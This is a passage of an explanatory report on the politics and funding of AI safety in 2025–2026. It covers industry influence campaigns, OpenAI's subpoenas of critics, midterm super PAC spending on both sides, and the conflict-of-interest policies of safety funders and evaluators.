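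The industry's allies also pay for persuasion. According to Pixel Envy, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, and a marketing agency working for the group offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the offer when the agency made it to her.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, a campaigner who investigates AI companies, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". According to Obsolete, "John Doomer" once replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, some of the violent language that the industry's allies blamed on safety campaigners came from an account linked to those allies.

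### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had already looked for a hidden backer behind its critics. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to send its critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in the evening. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode was supporting and that had no obvious connection with Musk's lawsuit.

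Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wondered who was funding these groups when several of them joined the opposition to its restructuring after Musk sued. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had some reason to ask both groups about coordination. But Encode denied taking Musk's money, and it is hard to see why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state safety bill to check whether that was true.

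Kwon defended the subpoenas in the same week that Sacks attacked Anthropic. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called the allegations Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate its critics. Whatever OpenAI intended, a legal demand costs a small nonprofit far more than it costs OpenAI. A group with four employees may have to spend its budget on lawyers, which gives other groups a reason to keep quiet.

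### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither company was acting responsibly. He gave up a well-paid job about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Employees of such companies usually earn their shares over several years, so he presumably lost any he hadn't yet earned and kept the rest. If he kept some, he also had a financial reason not to frighten investors.

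People had resigned with similar warnings before, but far fewer had noticed. Fortune (2026) gives the comparison:

| Who left | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Fortune calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. The large safety donors were also active in May 2024 and February 2026, so money alone can't explain the difference. The Hugging Face breach in July had given people a concrete example, and AI systems had become much more capable. Researchers had published estimates of the odds of a catastrophe for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that leading researchers put those odds at 10%, 20% or more.

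Within days Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the general idea. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military into submission. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". In the same weeks, Bass claimed that METR was on Anthropic's payroll.

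Effective altruism was a convenient target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement's members in which 70% leaned left, more than two thirds were men, and the average age was 32. The article attributes the attacks to the Trump administration's fear of losing ground to China and of a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had pushed up. Neither the survey results nor these motives are evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

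Johnston then tried to find out who was behind the attacks. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Posts on each theme had appeared before Coxon resigned and rose sharply just afterwards.

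Much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included Andreessen's venture capital firm, the podcast *All-In*, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, a group that Sacks backs. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), that group planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as hype.

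The study is better evidence of who took part than of coordination. Coxon's post was the biggest AI story of the month, so accounts that dislike AI safety would probably all have written about it at once without coordinating. Johnston also chose accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, and didn't run the same analysis on the advocates' supporters. If he had, he would probably have found another sharp rise in the same week, with many accounts tied to safety groups.

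Johnston isn't a neutral observer either. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that campaigns against what it regards as bad behaviour by AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed it, among other groups. It relies on donations, and donors who worry about AI are its natural supporters. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. He concludes that the accusation applies equally to the accusers and their targets. That seems right, but a charge of hypocrisy doesn't clear either side.

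### Both sides' money in the midterms

Election spending is easier to compare because super PACs must report it. In Gage's count of spending in the 2026 midterms, Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million on the industry's side. Committees that favour stricter rules, whose side complains about industry money, spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much.

Others have counted differently. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports a total that includes gifts from individuals, such as researchers at AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) looked at the industry's main network three weeks before the vote.

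| Count | For light regulation | For stricter rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Super PACs' spending on races, to 6 November |
| Hashim and Irwin | $28.4 million | not counted | Leading the Future and its affiliates, to mid-October |
| Curi | not counted | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| Sledge | $50.7 million for both sides | | The two largest networks, primaries only |
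| Molly White, cited by Stan | $79 million for both sides | | 68 House and Senate seats |

The industry figure in the first row is lower than the one in the second, although it covers a longer period and more groups, so the two counts can't include exactly the same spending. Gage's data come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication that belongs to the Tarbell Center and so has links to safety donors. But the tracker uses official filings, which anyone who suspects bias can look up. It checks these filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

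Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million and still had more than $20 million, which leaves roughly half unaccounted for. Some of the $100 million had probably been pledged but not paid, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff revolted. Advertising by Build American AI would also not be counted as spending on candidates.

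The safety side's figure also has gaps. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million but, Sledge reports, barred the group from spending it on elections. The group can still use the money for advertisements about AI policy and ask other donors to pay for election campaigns. The $44.4 million also includes committees of "AI populists", some backed by teachers' unions, whose main worry isn't extinction.

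Both accusations apply to Anthropic's gift. Anthropic sells AI and is the largest known backer of Public First, a network that asks for binding rules on companies like Anthropic. Sacks can reasonably call it an interested party. But the donors to Leading the Future also own shares in companies that the rules would affect, and no large network available to voters in 2026 was free of AI money.

Some of the money for AI safety was given in response to money from the industry. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing how much Leading the Future had raised. He feared that politicians would stop saying anything about AI if a rich group was ready to punish them. Other donors gave similar reasons.

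The spending doesn't seem to have achieved much for either side. In a Democratic primary in New York in June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for aggressive federal regulation.

In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Tomorrow Together, a populist committee, opposed six candidates, and all six lost. But the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and most of the defeated candidates were Republicans. Public First supported candidates from both parties who ran on much the same platform. The Democrats it supported won, and most of the Republicans lost. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered more than which side of the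 AI debate funded them.

### Did the attacks reduce concern?

The attacks on effective altruism did not visibly reduce public concern about AI. Forlini cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and writes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began. Johnston mentions polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI rose more in importance to the public in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole previous year.

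In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Data centres raise many worries besides extinction, and voters could name several factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. This admission is somewhat more credible because their employer, the Center for AI Safety, would have liked AI to rank first. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

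These polls can't show what would have happened without the attacks. Coxon's warning, the breach and the attacks all reached people within about two months, so the attacks may have made the rise smaller. They may also have moved Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions, which a national average would hide. A pollster could test for these effects by showing a random half of a sample the Pentagon's slogan or Trump's post and then asking everyone about the danger.

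Johnston thought the attacks were working, but he was judging by their effect on politicians and the White House rather than on the public. Even that effect was limited. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and ordered a report on AI risks, including losing control of AI models. Hashim and Irwin report that the force put Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous a few weeks earlier, in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents.

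## Rules meant to limit conflicts of interest, and the evidence on them

Safety groups can't stop politicians from questioning their motives, but they can adopt conflict-of-interest rules that give critics less to complain about. Medicine and large charitable foundations have used such rules for decades. In AI safety the rules are mostly voluntary, and many organisations don't publish theirs.

### What the organisations have put in writing

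Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their work. They must update it at least once a year and "err on the side of disclosure". The legal team then recommends a response, which can range from informing the grant's approver of the conflict to requiring the investigator to withdraw.

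The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend board meetings as observers instead. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the public version from 2025, had no section on boards, even though Karnofsky had earlier sat on OpenAI's board.

Both versions ban staff from trading shares on a restricted list, but the ban doesn't require them to sell shares they already own. The rules apply only to staff, so a grantmaker must report a friendship with an applicant, but the rules don't cover a donor whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price.

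The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed this year, asked for comments on a draft policy in 2020. The draft, set out in *Request for Feedback*, required a fund manager to withdraw if an applicant was a close relative or current partner. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could still vote if the fund disclosed this publicly. Two years later EA Funds, the fund's parent, shared a trial policy whose default was instead to "recuse yourself from discussing the grant and voting on it". The trial policy did not require public disclosure.

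SFF doesn't seem to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. According to one recommender's account of an earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on them at the first meeting. A recommender who had a conflict with a group could answer questions about it but couldn't join the discussion or direct money to the group.

Grantees vary even more. The blog post *Make CoI Policies Public* (jefftk, 2023) found that several effective altruist organisations had not published their conflict-of-interest policies, although the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish theirs. The last four organisations in the table have all received SFF recommendations.

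| Organisation | What the public can read | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A summary of its internal policy | Investigators list close ties, and lawyers recommend a response |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A 2020 draft and a later trial version | Mostly disclosure at first, then mostly recusal |
| SFF | Apparently no written policy | In practice, conflicted recommenders stand aside |
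| METR | A policy | Reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports |
| Rethink Priorities | Nothing on its website in 2023, but a policy on request | Not public |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | In 2023, only a statement that it had a policy | Not public |
| SaferAI | No policy | None published |

Publishing an existing policy takes almost no effort and, as jefftk argued, lets people with a complaint check which rule the organisation was supposed to follow.

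### Public and private disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, however much they differ otherwise.

Open Philanthropy used to publish its grantmakers' personal ties, as it did for the OpenAI grant. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017, five months after recommending that grant, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It said some public disclosures seemed to "unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". Staff still had to report relationships internally.

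That concern is reasonable for romances and friendships, but weaker for jobs and board seats. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* names three staff members who used to work for IDinsight, a research organisation that GiveWell has funded, and says that GiveWell's chief executive sits on Open Philanthropy's board. Publishing this has evidently not stopped GiveWell from hiring people.

Coefficient Giving has other reasons for publishing less about its grants in general. Its *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* warns that opponents could use details of grantees' plans against them, and that staff could face harassment. The worry about harassment looks sensible after September's attacks on effective altruism. But as one critic pointed out in the debate over the Long-Term Future Fund's draft, such reasons have little to do with whether a grantmaker is friends with an applicant.

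The same critic compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, whose few owners can ask to see anything, and the Long-Term Future Fund to a public company, whose investors depend on what it publishes. The comparison was a fair defence of Open Philanthropy's privacy in 2020, when it mainly advised Moskovitz and Tuna. It is less convincing now that Open Philanthropy directs more than $200 million a year from other donors, unless all of them can see the internal lists.

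### When disclosure makes advice worse

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. There were two groups in which advisers earned more for high guesses, and the guessers were told about this incentive in only one of them.

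| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The guessers went $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but the extra $2.67 didn't offset the $4 increase. Cain and colleagues say advisers exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice and felt morally freer to mislead people who had been warned.

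The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. That was partly luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up. But individual guesses were less accurate, and the guessers earned less money.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found more evidence for both reasons. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A reader could compare Anthropic's risk report with METR's review in this way, although METR has ties of its own.

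Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers get feedback, face penalties or work under strong professional norms. AI risk organisations have reputations to protect, so the coin-jar results may exaggerate the problem for them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Listeners would find it much harder to judge a researcher who sincerely fears AI and also lives on donations.

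The idea that disclosure gives people moral permission to exaggerate also has a limit. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a preregistered meta-analysis, found strong support for moral licensing when other people can see what someone does, but inconclusive support when nobody is watching. This limit matters little here because funding pages are public.

None of these studies tested AI warnings, and the risk seems greater for a face-to-face adviser than for a website. Readers may also discount too much. In the study of invented drug trials, doctors marked down company-funded research even when its methods were rigorous. A list of donors at the bottom of a page doesn't correct anyone's judgement by itself, but disclosure is still worth having because journalists and rivals can use it even if ordinary readers don't.

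### Medical researchers and tax returns

Medical researchers have stricter duties. US researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health must tell their institution about related financial interests worth more than $5,000. The institution decides whether there is a conflict and how to manage it, and must give the public information about conflicts involving senior researchers. The rule covers companies as well as universities. The company care.coach, for example, wrote its *Financial Conflict of Interest* policy to comply with it. Drug and device makers must also report payments to doctors in a public database, so the public needn't rely on doctors to disclose them.

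No comparable rule makes an AI company report what it gives an outside evaluator. The federal rule for medical research applies to particular grants and not to every health charity, so *Who Funds the Watchdogs* goes too far when it argues that disclosure would be mandatory if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that evaluated its drugs. But medical journals expect authors to declare their interests, so a researcher who disclosed nothing would have trouble publishing.

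These duties haven't removed the conflicts. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (*PLoS Medicine* editors, 2012) reports that nearly 70% of the task force revising American psychiatry's manual of mental disorders had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, despite a new policy on conflicts. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of a leading medical journal, on one reason disclosure may not help readers. He says only a specialist can easily recognise a biased opinion, so everyone else has to guess at the doctor's motives.

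Most US charities must file an annual tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It shows income, spending, assets, the pay of senior staff and certain deals with insiders. The charity must also state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it doesn't have to attach it. Effective Ventures, for example, wrote in its 2021 filing that it dealt with conflicts through monthly check-ins under a handbook that readers couldn't see.

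The public version of the form usually leaves out donors' names, so Redwood's filings show that its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, but not who stopped giving. Readers can find some of the missing names in funders' own disclosures. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $25 million for Redwood over the years, and private foundations have to report both their donors and their grants.

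Funding for small projects is harder to trace because many have no tax return of their own. In 2025, AI Safety Camp and several other SFF grantees received their money through a charity called Ashgro, and AI Lab Watch received its grant through Lightcone. The projects' finances appear within their hosts' totals. SFF lists its grants publicly, but a project's other donors can stay hidden.

### Recusal when the expert is a friend

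Recusal rules keep people with a conflict of interest out of the decision. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy called it "too lax" and wanted managers to withdraw whenever a close friend or active collaborator applied. The manager who wrote it replied that usually only one or two people at the fund understood a given project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The manager argued that the fund could spend at most about an hour of everyone's time on each grant, so if the expert withdrew, the others would have to take the expert's word anyway or turn down some of the best applications.

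Whether recusal helps depends on how badly friendship distorts the expert's judgement. Suppose a fund gets 100 applications, 30 of them good. Each grant costs one unit, and a good one produces three units of benefit while a bad one produces none. If the expert backs all 30 good projects and 20 bad ones, the grants produce 90 units of benefit and cost 50, for a net gain of 40. Colleagues who know little might back 15 good projects and 15 bad ones, for a net gain of 15. On these invented figures, recusal is better only if the expert would back more than 45 of the 70 bad applications.

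If the expert can brief colleagues before withdrawing, the colleagues might back 25 good projects and 15 bad ones. The net gain is then 35, and recusal is better if the expert would have backed more than 25 bad projects. EA Funds' later policy allowed this kind of briefing. It also allowed a conflicted judge to decide if nobody else could, because EA Funds preferred "an evaluation with conflict of interest over none".

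The calculation leaves out effects over time. If a fund keeps paying its managers' friends, applicants will learn to make friends with managers, and outsiders may stop applying. Strict recusal instead penalizes close contact, because a project that works closely with a grantmaker loses its best-informed supporter.

### Delegation at SFF

Tallinn lets recommenders evaluate applications, which puts some distance between his AI investments and his grants. One participant in an online discussion thought this was the purpose, while another who seemed to know the process thought his reasons were mostly unrelated. Whatever his reasons, the arrangement makes it harder for him to punish a particular critic.

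A more ordinary conflict arose in SFF's 2025 round, when two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were among the six recommenders on the Main Track. MIRI got $1,607,000, but only $46,000 came from that track. The rest came from the Freedom Track, which had three other recommenders. This is what one would expect if Soares and Bourgon had stood aside. But SFF published totals for each track rather than each person's choices, and one of the Freedom Track recommenders was anonymous, so outsiders can't check much further.

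Tallinn also keeps some control over the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) notes that he could make final adjustments to the 2025 grants. He also sits on an SFF committee that makes grants without applications, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's description. Recommenders who want to be invited again may try to guess what he would like.

### Refusing the money or selling the shares

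An organisation can avoid some conflicts of interest by refusing money from AI companies. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that these companies have reason to prefer safety work that helps their finances, and that outside researchers may feel freer to criticise them. Its example is a $10 million fund that several companies set up, which focused mainly on attacking models to find weaknesses and testing them for dangerous abilities. Both are useful, but theoretical work and training for newcomers would need other funding.

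Under METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees, an Anthropic engineer with $50,000 of shares can't give to METR, while Tallinn, a much larger investor, has given through SFF. This may be reasonable, since employees are closer to the work METR evaluates, but the rule reduces ties to staff more than ties to shareholders. A ban on gifts from all AI shareholders would be very hard to enforce, since anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns some AI shares.

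The LessWrong writer Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid seeming to approve of its plans and partly because he feared that owning shares would bias his thinking. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism of his own choice to invest. He replied that Anthropic would easily have found other investors, and that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He conceded that this policy works poorly if AI arrives very soon, because he can't quickly sell shares in private companies.

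One Anthropic employee decided to keep their company shares for now, citing possible donations, family, security and the freedom to change jobs. The employee acknowledged that shareholders could lose a great deal if the company chose safety over profit. One proposal is to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, without cutting their total pay. This would remove their direct interest in the share price, although they would still want to keep their jobs.

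### Reserves, small donors and new funds

A reserve lets an organisation keep operating for a time after losing a donor. Redwood kept working through 2024 with almost no new income, and the $6.5 million it had left would have lasted more than two years at that year's rate of spending. But an organisation needs funding to build a reserve, and will need new funding once the reserve is spent.

Having many small donors also reduces each donor's influence over a group. SFF now encourages groups to find small donors by promising some of its money as matching grants, partly to increase the "independence of organizations receiving recommendations". About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025 was in matching grants. Small donors still fall far short of meeting MIRI's needs, however. Its 350 donors in December 2025 gave about 22% of what it planned to spend the next year. Small donors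 can also share a bias. If they all give because a group is alarming, the group will find it just as hard to become less alarming as it would if it relied on one rich donor with the same motive.

Funds meant to be independent have had trouble separating from older ones. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, August 2023) announced that EA Funds was distancing itself from Open Philanthropy but also had a matching arrangement with it. The ARM Fund argues for independence from AI companies, but it has joined Lightcone Commons alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz.

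The end of the Long-Term Future Fund shows how closely these bodies are connected. Its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which one of them, Oliver Habryka, had recently started. *Closing the LTFF* reports that Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluators' fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This is a concrete remedy, worth $50,000 on every $1 million, but the transfer still helps a new platform attract attention.

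The remaining quarter goes to a new Transformative AI Fund with a different manager. The fund plans to let people apply at any time without an introduction, which might help applicants who don't know anyone in the field. An outgoing manager of the old fund will advise the new one.

### Too weak, or a distraction

Some critics want outright bans. One argued that a charity shouldn't fund any organisation that employs the partner of one of its own staff, even if that staff member has no part in the decision, because another funder can step in if the work is good enough. Somebody then checked the rules of the Carnegie and Gates foundations and the guidance of the National Council of Nonprofits, and found that all three required disclosure and sometimes recusal, but none banned such grants. A ban would do more harm in AI safety than in most fields, because one funder supplies about half the money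 and there may be nobody else to step in.

Others have called for a movement to sell AI shares, or for every institution to list its funders on its website. Listing funders is much easier, and several evaluators already do something close to it.

People who think the rules are a distraction point out that almost everyone in a small field knows each other. The *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (2025) tells moderators, "We don't need to be incredibly paranoid about conflicts of interest". It asks them to report conflicts internally and let someone else take the lead when a conflict is serious. That seems adequate for deciding whether to delete a rude comment, but a $10 million grant or a judgment on whether a company's AI is safe justifies more precautions.

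A climate researcher who joined one of these debates suggested paying somebody "with no strings attached" to investigate conflicts of interest in AI safety. The researcher said companies with money at stake had delayed climate action for years. The researcher didn't claim to know whether the same thing was happening in AI, but wanted someone to find out. A small donor could pay for the first few months, but a permanent investigator would need a larger budget, probably from one of the funders under investigation.
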